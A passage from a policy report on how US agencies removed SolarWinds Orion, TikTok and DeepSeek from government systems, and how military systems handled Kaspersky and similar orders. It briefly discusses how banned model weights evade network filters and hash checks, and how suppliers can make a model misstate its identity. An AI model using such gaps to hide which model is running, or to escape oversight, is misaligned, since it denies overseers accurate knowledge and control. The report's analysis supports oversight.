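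An AI model could leave similar cleanup work even without a foreign intruder. Officials may have to review decisions they based on its answers. If the model also acted as an agent, writing code and using accounts on an agency's behalf, it may have left behind software, access permissions and altered records. Cutting off its access would stop it from doing more, but staff would still have to find what it had already done, and they could trace only what the agency had logged.

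### Rebuilding and reconnecting

SolarWinds was itself a victim of the attack, and CISA expected from the start that agencies would eventually reinstall Orion. It relaxed the directive in stages.

On December 18, five days after the first order, CISA narrowed the list of affected versions to the five that contained the back door. The original range had also included clean versions, so some agencies had disconnected harmless copies. An agency could now turn such a copy back on if the copy had never run an affected version, a search had found no sign of intruders, and the agency accepted the remaining risk. But agencies could not yet install SolarWinds patches, because CISA was still assessing whether to allow them, so any agency that turned Orion back on had to run old software with known flaws.

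CISA reversed the rule on patches on December 30. By then, the National Security Agency (NSA) had examined a newer version, 2020.2.1 HF2, and verified that it no longer contained the known malicious code. CISA required every clean copy still connected to a federal network to be on that version by close of business the next day.

The guidance of January 6, 2021, finally covered agencies that had run the back door. It sorted networks into three categories:

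| Network's history | What the agency could do |
|---|---|
| Never ran an affected version | Run Orion, after updating it and tightening its security |
| Ran an affected version, but an investigation found nothing beyond the back door's first contact with the intruders | Rebuild Orion and reconnect it, after telling CISA how it had ruled out further activity |
| Ran an affected version and had evidence of further intrusion | Keep the machines disconnected and consult CISA |

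An agency whose investigation found no further intrusion could begin to reconnect Orion 24 days after the original directive. To do so, it had to install Orion afresh on a new copy of Windows and change every password the old server had used. It also had to keep Orion off the public internet, put its main components on separate machines and store its logs for at least 180 days. An agency that could neither investigate nor search for known signs of intrusion had to assume a breach and ask CISA to help find outside specialists. Agencies with few technical staff may therefore have waited longer even if nobody had entered their networks.

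CISA (2021) let agencies reconnect Orion only if they accepted the risk of running it. Its full guidance explained that the intruders had spent a long time inside SolarWinds' development process, so they probably knew the code well enough to find other weaknesses that would remain after the back door was removed. CISA nonetheless required agencies that kept Orion to install future SolarWinds updates within 48 hours of release. This helped protect them against newly discovered flaws, but it also required them to trust the channel that had delivered the back door.

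The NSA could look for a known piece of malicious code in the new version of Orion. A retrained AI model would be harder to check, because a dangerous tendency would not normally be confined to one removable file. Testers would have to judge from the model's behavior whether the tendency was gone, and they might not test the circumstances that bring it out.

### What agencies lost in the meantime

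While Orion was off, agencies lost a tool for monitoring and managing their networks when they most needed to look for intruders. In its January guidance, CISA told agencies to weigh the risk of running Orion against its value for "agency network visibility". Wales mentioned no interruption to public services in either of his Senate testimonies. There may have been none, because a network can keep carrying traffic without its monitoring software. The immediate burden falls on technicians, who may learn of faults later and have to check devices by other means.

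This probably helped agencies act so quickly, since they could disconnect Orion without a replacement ready. They could do the same with an AI model that staff use only as a convenience, but not with one that processes applications or runs part of a system, because that work would stop until people or another product took over.

### Closing the directive

CISA wrote that the directive would last until every agency had applied the forthcoming patch or CISA ended it in some other way. It formally remained in force for just over five years. *CISA Closes 10 Emergency Directives as Vulnerability Catalog Takes Over* (Arghire, 2026) reported that CISA announced the closure on January 8, 2026.

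CISA retired seven of the ten directives because a standing directive now covered the flaws they addressed. But according to its announcement in HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026), it retired the Orion directive because the directive had achieved its objectives, its requirements no longer matched current risks, and changes in practice had made it obsolete. The announcement does not give the date the last agency finished, so the directive's closure cannot show how long it took to remove the intruders.

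## TikTok on government devices, from 2022

TikTok is a video-sharing app that the Beijing-based company ByteDance wholly owned until January 2026. US officials feared that the Chinese government could use its legal powers over ByteDance to get data about American users, including federal employees who had the app on their work phones.

Agencies bought Kaspersky and Orion, but employees usually installed TikTok themselves, and few agencies needed it for their work. TikTok runs mainly on the company's servers, so people can watch it in a web browser without the app. Agencies therefore had to block the connection as well as delete the app, much as they would with a hosted AI model.

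### The act and its deadlines

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No TikTok on Government Devices Act in March 2020, and it became law on December 29, 2022, as part of a large spending act. A month later he pressed OMB to implement it faster, according to his office's announcement, *Hawley Demands OMB Expedite Implementation of TikTok Ban on Government Devices* (2023). The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State had banned the app by then, according to Good Morning America's *Biden admin gives federal agencies 30 days to ban TikTok*.

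OMB Director Shalanda Young (2023) issued *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (M-23-13) on February 27, 2023, the last of the 60 days Congress had allowed. The memorandum gave every executive agency three deadlines. It covered TikTok and any successor from ByteDance, but not unrelated ByteDance apps.

| Deadline in 2023 | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| March 29 (day 30) | Find TikTok on their systems, remove it, prevent new installations, block internet traffic to it, and set up a process for exceptions |
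| May 28 (day 90) | Keep TikTok out of the requirements of new contracts, and change or stop using existing contracts that might involve it; confirm to OMB that the day-30 work was complete |
| June 27 (day 120) | Write the ban into new solicitations and contract extensions where the contractor might use information technology; report the number of exceptions |

Agencies had 30 days to finish removing TikTok, whereas the Kaspersky directive only required them to start removal by day 90. If an agency's work made the 30-day deadline impossible to meet, it had to tell the federal chief information officer beforehand. As proof of completion, each agency again submitted its own report, signed by its chief information officer.

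### Exceptions

Agencies could grant exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Law enforcement included investigations of possible federal crimes. National security could include military and intelligence activities, as well as urgent work in a declared disaster. Security researchers could use the app to look for vulnerabilities or investigate suspected foreign influence. In each case, Young told agencies to allow TikTok only where it was critical to their mission and they had no workable alternative.

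The agency head or a delegate had to approve each exception for a specific program or operation, and could not exempt a whole agency. A written record of each exception had to give its date, category, circumstances and duration, and the steps taken to keep TikTok away from sensitive data. The agency had to renew or end each exception within a year.

OMB routinely received only the number of exceptions in each category and had to ask for the records behind them. Agencies did not have to report activities under title 50 of the U.S. Code, which includes intelligence work, so even a complete set of reports would have understated the number of exceptions.

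### Removing an app from a central console

An agency normally controls its phones through mobile device management software, which lets an administrator set rules for every enrolled phone at once. The administrator can leave an app off the list of permitted downloads, delete installed copies remotely and stop phones from opening particular websites. Filters on the agency's network can block the same sites on office computers. The agency can do all this without collecting the devices or relying on staff to cooperate.

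The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had most of this in place before the act passed. Its managers said they had always blocked TikTok on IRS computers. In October 2022 they blocked the website on 6,300 phones, which also could not download the app. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying With the No TikTok* (2023) reports that inspectors tested devices at three IRS offices on June 1, 2023, and confirmed that the block worked everywhere except in the criminal investigation division. Their test, which involved little more than trying to open a website, is much better evidence than a signed statement.

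However, a filter blocks only the sites and apps on its list. In May 2023 the Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, told its bureaus to block 26 more sites and apps connected with ByteDance. When the inspectors tried them two weeks later, IRS computers blocked 25, but IRS phones blocked only five. The inspectors could not find a current website or app for nine of the 26, so the real gap on phones was probably smaller. IRS staff started closing the gap as soon as they heard the results.

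Some administrators rely on users to remove apps even from phones the administrators manage. When the House of Representatives extended its TikTok ban to other ByteDance apps in 2024, its administrative office planned to contact people who had any of those apps and have them remove them. Staff would hear about blocks on the desktop and browser versions in the following weeks, according to Roll Call's *House to block, remove ByteDance apps from official devices* (2024).

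Jonathan Alboum, a former chief information officer at the Department of Agriculture, said in FedScoop's *TikTok can be on government phones. Managing it comes next* that agencies without central control end up tracking compliance through "emails and spreadsheets". He now works for ServiceNow, which sells software for this kind of task, so he has an interest in the argument. But the IRS audit supports his claim, because most of the devices that could still reach TikTok were outside the main management system.

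### What the audit found

The inspectors found four groups of devices that the IRS had not brought under the ban:

| Group | Size | IRS response |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigators' phones | More than 2,800 | Refused to block them all; planned a process for exceptions |
| Criminal investigators able to reach TikTok by computer | About 900 employees | Agreed to check whether their software complied |
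| Communications staff's phones for monitoring social media | 23 | Blocked TikTok in August 2023 |
| People using personal phones for IRS work | About 770 | Agreed to consult OMB |

These figures show who could have reached TikTok or was outside the IRS's control, but not how many people used TikTok or had it installed.

The criminal investigation division managed its phones separately, using a different vendor's software. The inspectors alerted it on April 13, two weeks after the deadline. On May 15 its chief told staff to find and remove TikTok on their devices, but by August the division had neither blocked the site nor asked the Treasury for an exception. Investigators did not need TikTok on these phones, since officials said they had another way to reach it.

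The IRS nevertheless rejected the recommendation to block the phones. It said it would set up a process for considering exceptions by January 2024, about ten months late. The inspectors replied that the IRS could not simply exempt everyone in the division who had a phone. IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel later told Bloomberg Law that the agency was still working through the exception process with the Treasury.

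The 900 employees reached TikTok through another company's browser-based software. Division officials saw no need for an exception because this software did not connect IRS computers directly to TikTok. The indirect connection may well have reduced the risk to IRS data, but it also let staff use a service that the agency was supposed to have blocked.

The IRS had left the 23 communications phones unmanaged because they never connected to its network, so users could download the TikTok app and open the website. Managers first told the users to stop searching TikTok and got written confirmation that none of them had the app. The IRS enrolled the phones in its management software more than four months after the deadline.

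All 23 phones and the criminal investigators' devices could still reach TikTok on May 28, when agencies had to confirm to OMB that they had finished. If the Treasury's chief information officer confirmed full compliance that day, the statement was wrong. If the 6,300 phones on which the IRS had blocked TikTok were the rest of its fleet, roughly three in ten IRS phones still had access. The audit covers one agency, and an agency with a single management system might have done much better.

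Central management also depends on knowing where the devices are. A later audit by the same inspector general, which MeriTalk reported in August 2026, examined more than 32,000 pieces of IRS equipment assigned to employees who had left in 2025. In April 2026, the agency still could not find 594 of those items. An administrator can send a deletion command to a missing phone, but the phone has to connect to a network to receive it.

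### Personal phones and contractors

The IRS lets some staff and contractors use their own phones for work, but it cannot control which apps they install or websites they visit. M-23-13 did not mention personal phones, and IRS managers concluded that it did not cover them. The inspectors asked OMB, which answered that the memo applied to any device used "to perform work by or on behalf of an agency".

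IRS officials repeated their position in August 2023 without having contacted OMB. They said they could not dictate what people did on their own phones without violating constitutional rights. This is a weak argument for doing nothing, because employees choose to join the program, and the IRS could have required them to keep TikTok off their phones as a condition of joining. Checking compliance would have been harder. The agency eventually agreed to consult OMB and update its rules as needed by October 2024, about a year and a half after the deadline.

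The government had even less control over contractors' devices, which it could regulate only through a contract clause, FAR 52.204-27. The interim rule that created the clause took effect on June 2, 2023, and appears in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2023–04; Introduction* (2023). The clause bars TikTok from equipment that a contractor uses under a federal contract, including employees' own phones, but not from personal phones that employees never use for the contract. Contractors must pass the same terms on to their subcontractors.

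Contracting officers had until July 3 to add the clause to open solicitations and to standing contracts under which agencies place repeated orders. Most other existing contracts would get it only when an agency extended them, so some contractors could lawfully keep TikTok longer.

More than 116,000 companies and other organizations had won federal contracts in the previous fiscal year. The regulators expected them to block and delete TikTok with tools they already had. Unlike the Kaspersky clause, the new one did not require contractors to report anything. Contractors also did not have to search their supply chains, and the law firm Faegre Drinker noted in *FAR Council's Interim Rule Bans Use of ByteDance Covered Application in Government Contracting* (2023) that the rule included no method of enforcement. The clause therefore gave the government no figures on how many contractors complied.

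Contractors could also read the clause narrowly, because it excludes equipment that a company acquires "incidental" to a federal contract. In *'No TikTok on Government Devices Act'*, Akin Gump's lawyers told companies with little federal work that they had strong arguments against a company-wide ban. The lawyers also thought these companies did not need to make employees delete TikTok from phones they hardly used for federal contracts.

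### How the ban ended

Political support for the ban had faded well before OMB withdrew it. President Trump tried to ban TikTok nationwide in 2020 but later credited it with helping him win the 2024 election, according to The Straits Times' *White House lifts curbs on TikTok use on US government devices*. The White House opened its own TikTok account in August 2025, a year before the device ban ended, NOTUS reported in *Federal Employees Can Use TikTok Again*. The account is unlikely to have encouraged agencies to enforce the ban strictly, though staff could have posted without breaking the rules by using a device that M-23-13 did not cover.

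A separate 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or have the app banned nationwide. The sale closed in January 2026, and a new joint venture now runs the US app. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX together hold 45 percent of the venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

The device ban had no exception for such a sale, so the White House asked the Justice Department whether it still applied. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act to the TikTok USDS Joint Venture* (2026). The act covers apps "developed or provided by" ByteDance or "an entity owned by" it. The lawyers reasoned that "owned", when used of a company, normally means a controlling stake, that the 2024 law allows foreign stakes below 20 percent, and that a minority shareholder could not force the venture to hand over data. They acknowledged that Congress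 might have wanted a stricter rule for government devices, but did not find this argument persuasive.

They also concluded that ByteDance had not "developed" the current app, because the joint venture was retraining its recommendation algorithm on US data. If an order identified an AI model by its developer, a company that took over the model and retrained it could make a similar argument, even if the retraining had not removed the danger.

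The lawyers relied heavily on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for the facts about ownership and security. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether ByteDance could still access or update the algorithm.

After the Justice Department gave its advice in February and March 2026, the White House told agencies that staff could download TikTok if their agency agreed, although M-23-13 was still formally in force. The department published its reasoning in an opinion dated July 16, and several agencies opened accounts on July 21. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2026), withdrew M-23-13 on August 10 in *Rescission of M-23-13*, writing that "TikTok may be used on government devices". He did not distinguish between versions of the app, although the legal opinion covers only the one available in the United States.

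Congress has not repealed the act, which would still apply to a version of TikTok that ByteDance controls. Agencies may also keep their own bans. FedScoop asked roughly two dozen large civilian agencies for their policies in August 2026, and only four answered clearly. The Office of Personnel Management allows limited personal use, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency decide case by case, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still prohibits the app. House and Senate rules also still bar the app for congressional staff, according to BGR's *TikTok Unbanned On Government Phones Despite Security Concerns*.

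The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.2202 Prohibition* (2026) still stated the ban in late August and referred contractors to M-23-13 for exceptions, two weeks after Vought had rescinded that memo. On the Justice Department's reading, this text no longer covers the US app, but a contractor who consulted only the regulation would not know that.

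## DeepSeek on government devices, from 2025

DeepSeek is an AI company based in Hangzhou, China. On January 20, 2025, it released a model called R1 and claimed it performed as well as OpenAI's o1, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). By late January, its chatbot was the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Governments began banning DeepSeek within weeks, in the first wave of bans aimed at an AI model.

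DeepSeek runs a hosted service, as TikTok does, but it also publishes the R1 weights under a license that lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute them. An agency can block every DeepSeek server and still have the model running on its own computers, or inside a product it buys from an American company.

### Separate bans by agencies and states

At first, US civilian agencies each acted on their own authority. NASA and the Commerce Department barred DeepSeek from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*, and the Pentagon had begun blocking it on January 28, 2025. Commerce bureaus announced the ban to staff by mass email. One email, quoted that March in Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on govt devices* (2025), said access was "broadly prohibited" on government equipment and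 told staff not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek".

Freifeld (2025) reports in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* that by then Virginia, Texas and New York had banned DeepSeek from state devices, and 21 state attorneys general had asked Congress for a law. Tennessee also restricted it, according to The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices*.

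Some state bans covered a single department. On February 27, 2025, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen (2025), barred his own staff from using DeepSeek "for any governmental purpose", which would include work on a personal phone. He told technicians to block access on department devices and required a waiver for any use in investigations. He also barred any outside party "wishing to do business" with the department from using DeepSeek. Read literally, this would stop a supplier from using DeepSeek even on work for other customers, and the department would have no practical way to check.

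### The bills in Congress

In February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed a ban on DeepSeek on federal devices, similar to the one on TikTok, according to AP's *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*. The bill, H.R. 1121, is dated February 7 in the U.S. House of Representatives' official record of the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). Senator Jacky Rosen introduced a Senate version, S. 765, on February 27.

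Neither bill had left committee by mid-2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 1121 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed the House bill as being with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and WTFVote's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* listed referral to committee as the Senate bill's latest action.

In June 2025, a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed to introduce a broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, in both houses, as ThePrint's *US lawmakers propose to introduce ‘No Adversarial AI Act’* reported. It would require the government to publish a list of AI models developed by foreign adversaries and update it every 180 days. Agencies could not buy or use a listed model unless the agency head approved it and notified Congress and OMB in writing, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). With a list, Congress would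 not have to write a new law for each company, but agencies could use a new model for almost six months before the next update.

### The Homeland Security order of 2026

The government-wide ban came under an existing law, the supply chain act of 2018 (FASCSA). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on July 24, 2026. The order covers civilian agencies, except for their national security systems and compartmented systems. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders, so this time all three officials with FASCSA powers acted against the same supplier. The civilian order covers the broadest range of products, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

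Mullin gave several reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain companies' data, and its hosted service collects personal information and may track users. Employees could therefore reveal sensitive information through the questions they type. He added that the models might contain malware or other security vulnerabilities, but the evidence about the models was thin. The research he cited had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out that the department did not claim that anyone had breached federal data.

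The order required agencies to remove covered products immediately or seek an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The Kaspersky directive had given agencies time to search and plan first. An agency could ask to keep a product or to have more time. Within 60 days of the order's issuance, it had to apply in writing, give a justification such as a mission-critical need, and describe how it would reduce the risk. CISA decides each request.

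The department did not make the order public until October 19, almost three months after it took effect and nearly four weeks after the 60-day window for requests had closed. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter June 26 and reports that requests are due 60 days in advance, but the order's cover and most other accounts support July 24 and a window of 60 days from issuance. Agencies presumably received the order directly, but a contractor who relied on the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, could not have known of it in time to help an agency customer apply.

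The order also triggers the FASCSA clause in civilian contracts, so contractors must now search for DeepSeek, including in products from subcontractors. They must report anything they find within three business days, as the law firm Wiley explained in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

### Australia's single order

Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, issued a mandatory direction on February 4, 2025, fifteen days after the release of R1 and almost 18 months before Mullin signed his order. She had concluded that DeepSeek posed an "unacceptable level of security risk", according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*.

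Foster could act quickly because Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework, a standing set of security rules, already let her issue binding directions. HRcareer's *DeepSeek sees government bans* (2025) reported that the DeepSeek direction applied to all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are the departments and agencies that are legally part of the national government rather than separate corporations it owns. Foster used the same power against Kaspersky later that month, more than seven years after the US directive.

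Entities had to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek products, applications and web services (Australian Government, *Protective Security Directions under PSPF*, 2025), and remove any copies they found. The official summary (Australian Government, *Direction 001-2025 on DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services*, 2025) does not mention a deadline for removal or a duty to report.

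The states, which run their own systems, issued matching rules. The Tasmanian Government (2025) made its direction effective immediately. The Western Australian Government (WA Government, 2025) required removal and told its entities to report compliance to its cyber security unit by February 19, fifteen days after Foster's direction. The South Australian Government excluded personal devices from its ruling. Within the month, Queensland replaced its DeepSeek policy with a general policy on restricted applications, according to the Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025). Officials can add other products to the general policy without writing new rules.

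South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Belgium, Italy and Taiwan banned officials from using it, and Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands restricted it, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026).

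### What counts as DeepSeek

Officials who ban "DeepSeek" could mean several things. Staff can use the phone app or the website. Software can query DeepSeek's servers automatically through a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights and run them, including an American cloud company that rents out access or a supplier that builds them into a product. Developers can also train a different model to imitate DeepSeek's answers, a method called distillation. The new model doesn't contain DeepSeek's weights.

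Three of the bans differ widely in how much of this they cover. The Commerce email is the narrowest. The state of Victoria's *Administrative Guideline* defined DeepSeek products as "all products, applications, solutions, websites and web services supplied directly or indirectly by DeepSeek". The Homeland Security order requires agencies to remove what DeepSeek and its affiliates provide, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The table gives the most natural reading of each text.

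| Form of DeepSeek | Commerce email, 2025 | Victorian guideline, 2025 | Homeland Security order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app and website | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Programming interface | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Weights on an agency's machine | Unclear | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Copy hosted by an American cloud company | Unclear | Probably covered | Probably covered |
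| Supplier's product that contains the model | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Another developer's model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |

The Commerce email prohibits access to "DeepSeek" in general, which could include the weights, but then lists only apps and websites. An employee who had downloaded the weights could reasonably think the ban did not cover them. The ban also applies only to government equipment, not to a contractor's servers.

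The important word in Victoria's guideline is "indirectly". Customers of a cloud company that hosts the weights get them indirectly from DeepSeek, because the company got them from DeepSeek. This reasoning hardly applies to a model that another developer distilled from DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek supplied only the answers used to train it. The guideline would cover the distilled versions of R1 that DeepSeek itself released, even though DeepSeek made them by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers.

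The scope of the Homeland Security order depends on what "implementations" means. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026) reports that the six-page order does not define the word or mention weights, but an AI system wrote that article, so it is weaker evidence than the law firms' accounts. On a narrow reading, the order covers products that contain or connect to a DeepSeek model. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* took it to cover "any technology built with the aid of" DeepSeek's models. That would include a distilled model, and even an ordinary program whose author used DeepSeek for help with the code. Nobody could enforce such a rule by inspection, because the finished program may show no trace of the help.

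Contractors face the same uncertainty about their own use of a banned product. When the government banned Acronis under the same act in 2025, lawyers wrote in The National Law Review that a company can easily tell whether it sells a banned product to the government, but that nobody yet knew how far the ban on using one extended.

The order's purchasing rule is also narrower than its removal rule. As Wiley quotes it, the purchasing rule names DeepSeek, its affiliates and "their products", but not other companies' products. Read literally, the order would let an agency buy a tool built on DeepSeek and then require the agency to remove it. The department probably did not intend this, and *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the ban on purchases covers third-party services too.

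Mullin named no other Chinese developer. An agency could comply by switching from DeepSeek to Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi, two other Chinese models that anyone can download. Officials recalling a model because it was unsafe would also have to decide whether to withdraw the models trained on its answers, because those models might have picked up the same fault.

### What an agency can detect

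The tools that agencies used against TikTok also work on DeepSeek's hosted service. The website, phone app and programming interface all contact DeepSeek's servers, so a network filter that blocks those addresses can stop all three and record attempts to reach them. Administrators can also check centrally managed devices for the app.

Neither method finds weights running on a local machine. Once downloaded, the model needs no connection, so the filter has nothing to block. The weights are a data file that a general-purpose program opens, as a media player opens a film. Staff may have permission to use that program with other models, and the app list shows the program but not the model it has loaded. Downloading the full R1 model might stand out in network records because it takes up several hundred gigabytes, but the smallest distilled version takes up only a few, and an employee could bring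 it in on a portable drive.

Technicians could search the disks for copies of the model's weights. They can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and an exact copy of the published weights has the same hash as the original. But changing one number in the file changes the hash, and users often alter the weights by compressing a model to fit a smaller computer or training it further on their own data. A specialist could still compare the altered model's structure and some of its numbers with the original, though the structure of the distilled versions would match Llama or Qwen instead. The search requires access to every machine, and skills that small agencies are unlikely to have.

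A copy of DeepSeek's model in an American cloud uses the cloud company's address, so an agency cannot block that address without losing its other services there. Because the connection is encrypted, a network filter usually cannot detect which model the user has chosen. The agency can learn more from its own cloud account, where the settings and bills normally show which models staff have used.

A supplier's product is harder still to check, because the agency sees only a connection to the supplier. Asking the product which model it uses proves little, since a supplier can instruct a model to give another name, and models sometimes misidentify themselves. Seemant Sehgal, whose company BreachLock sells security testing, warned in Global Security Mag's *DHS bans DeepSeek AI products across federal civilian agencies* (2026) that such a product would send users' questions through "the same infrastructure"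 without their knowledge. Users may indeed not know which model answers them, but their questions go to DeepSeek only if the product uses DeepSeek's own service. If the supplier runs the weights on its own servers, the questions stay there.

The interim precautions in the Homeland Security order suit the hosted service best. The department encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out, keep better logs, control the export of data and flag unusual activity until they finish removal. These steps could reveal an employee sending documents to China. They would probably miss a model on a disconnected laptop, but that gap is tolerable for the main danger Mullin described, because that copy cannot send anything to China. The gap would be unacceptable if the danger were the model's own behavior, since a local copy would give the same bad advice or write the same harmful code as a hosted one.

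### Evidence of compliance

CISA has a dedicated team to oversee the order, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. But MeriTalk, CyberScoop and Wiley, all writing about three months after the order took effect, give no figures for how many agencies had found DeepSeek, removed it or asked for an exception. ExecutiveGov's account of what agencies must do includes no inventory or completion report like those Homeland Security required for Kaspersky. The first annual review of the order, due by July 2027, may produce figures.

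Contractors' reports could give the first evidence of DeepSeek inside other companies' products. However, as Wiley describes the duty, contractors must report only what they find, whereas the Kaspersky directive also required "none found" reports. If a contractor sends no report, the government cannot tell whether the contractor found nothing or never searched.

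## What military and classified systems did in the first four cases

Civilian agencies' reports that they had removed Kaspersky or disconnected Orion covered only the part of the government subject to Homeland Security's directives. The Defense Department alone runs more than 15,000 classified and unclassified networks and cloud environments, with over 3.2 million endpoints and 145,000 mobile devices, according to DoW OIG (2026). DoW OIG is the Pentagon's inspector general, whose reports also appear under DoD OIG because the department adopted "Department of War" as a second name in September 2025.

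In all four cases the military acted before the civilian agencies or at about the same time, usually under its own orders, which did not always match the civilian ones. Much less is public about whether military units complied, and the intelligence agencies appear to have published almost nothing. Both may have acted without publishing figures.

| Product | Separate military or intelligence order | Timing compared with the civilian order | Rule shared with civilian agencies | Public evidence of the result |
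|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Military order, August 3, 2017 | About six weeks earlier | Statutory ban from October 2018 | Defense Department testified that it found none |
| Orion | Military order, December 2020 | Same month | None | Defense Department reported no sign of a breach; audit classified |
| TikTok | Military ban, January 2020 | About three years earlier | The 2022 act | Audit of unauthorized apps, with the details redacted |
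| DeepSeek | Pentagon block, January 28, 2025; two later FASCSA orders | Block began about 18 months earlier | None | No known figures |

### Who gives the orders

The Defense Department's chief information officer sets policy, such as how units must keep inventories of their equipment. Urgent orders come from the department's network command, formally called Joint Force Headquarters–Department of Defense Information Network, which is part of U.S. Cyber Command. It divides the network into 45 areas that roughly match the department's main organizations, and each area's commander or director must carry out the command's orders.

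Each intelligence agency is responsible for protecting its own national security systems. The director of the NSA is also the government-wide National Manager for these systems under a 1990 presidential directive. But until 2022, the NSA had no power to issue binding directives like Homeland Security's.

### National Security Memorandum 8

President Biden gave the NSA that power on January 19, 2022, in National Security Memorandum 8, published as the White House's *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community* (2022). The White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2022), describes the power as "modeled on" Homeland Security's.

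The memorandum covers national security systems and the other military and intelligence systems that Homeland Security's directives leave out. The National Manager can issue an emergency directive on much the same grounds as Homeland Security, or on intelligence that an adversary is able to attack and intends to. Before issuing a binding operational directive, the National Manager must coordinate with the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence, depending on whose systems it would affect. Both kinds of directive can cover systems that a contractor runs for an agency.

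Biden did not make civilian directives apply automatically to classified systems. Instead, the memorandum sets out a procedure for keeping the two sets of directives in step:

1. Homeland Security and the NSA immediately send each other any directive they issue, subject to the rules on sharing classified information.
2. The recipient considers whether to adopt the same requirements for its own systems.
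3. Within seven days, it tells the president's national security adviser what it has decided and why, with a timeline if it will adopt them.

If Homeland Security ordered a dangerous AI model off civilian systems, the NSA could therefore order it off military and classified systems at once, or take a week to decide and then decline. But like Homeland Security, the NSA can use this power only when there is a threat to information security.

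Agency heads can also exempt their own systems from the memorandum, and its wording suggests that this covers directives too. They can exempt systems used for military, intelligence or sensitive law enforcement work if compliance is impracticable or would harm national security. They can also exempt systems whose connection to the US government is secret, and software bought for security research. The agency must tell the NSA what the system does, why it accepts the risk and how a breach would affect its mission. If the NSA objects, it can only ask the agency head to refer the dispute to the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence. Under the DeepSeek order, by contrast, CISA decides whether a civilian agency gets an exemption.

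Each agency keeps its own inventory of national security systems and its own list of exemptions, which the NSA can consult under agreed arrangements. The memorandum allows the information agencies report about their exemptions to be classified as high as top secret. Outsiders would probably not see these records, even if every agency kept them perfectly.

The memorandum came too late to apply to Kaspersky, Orion or the military's own TikTok ban. The two known DeepSeek orders for military and intelligence systems used FASCSA instead.

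### Kaspersky: an earlier order, and a search that found nothing

The network command issued Task Order 17-0207, "Kaspersky Activity", 41 days before Acting Secretary Duke signed the civilian directive. Essye Miller, the Defense Department's deputy chief information officer for cybersecurity, told the House about the order in her written testimony, *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2017). She said the department had "implemented the intent" of the civilian directive. The task order was a parallel rule, and its text is not public.

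Miller testified that the department had searched its systems and found none of the ten Kaspersky products listed in the directive published by CISA. She said the search had stayed within the directive's requirements, which excluded embedded code, so the search probably excluded it too.

Her statement is plausible, because the department had licenses for two other antivirus programs, McAfee and Symantec, and Kaspersky was not on its list of approved products. However, Defense One's *Pentagon Scrubbing Kaspersky Software from Its Networks* (2017) reported that Assistant Secretary of Defense Kenneth Rapuano had told senators a month earlier that officials "have instructed the removal of Kaspersky from all DOD information systems". The department had also funded a contract in late 2014 for Kaspersky on 150 computers at the US embassy in Cairo, though it is unclear whether anyone installed the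 software on military computers.

These accounts can all be true. Rapuano's instruction may have been a precaution, or units may have removed some copies between August and the search that Miller described. In the House transcript, Miller says there are "currently" no contracts for the software, which does not rule out an earlier one that had expired. But she did not say what units had found in August, so the public record does not show whether the military removed Kaspersky quickly or had hardly any to remove. She offered to give the committee more details in a classified setting.

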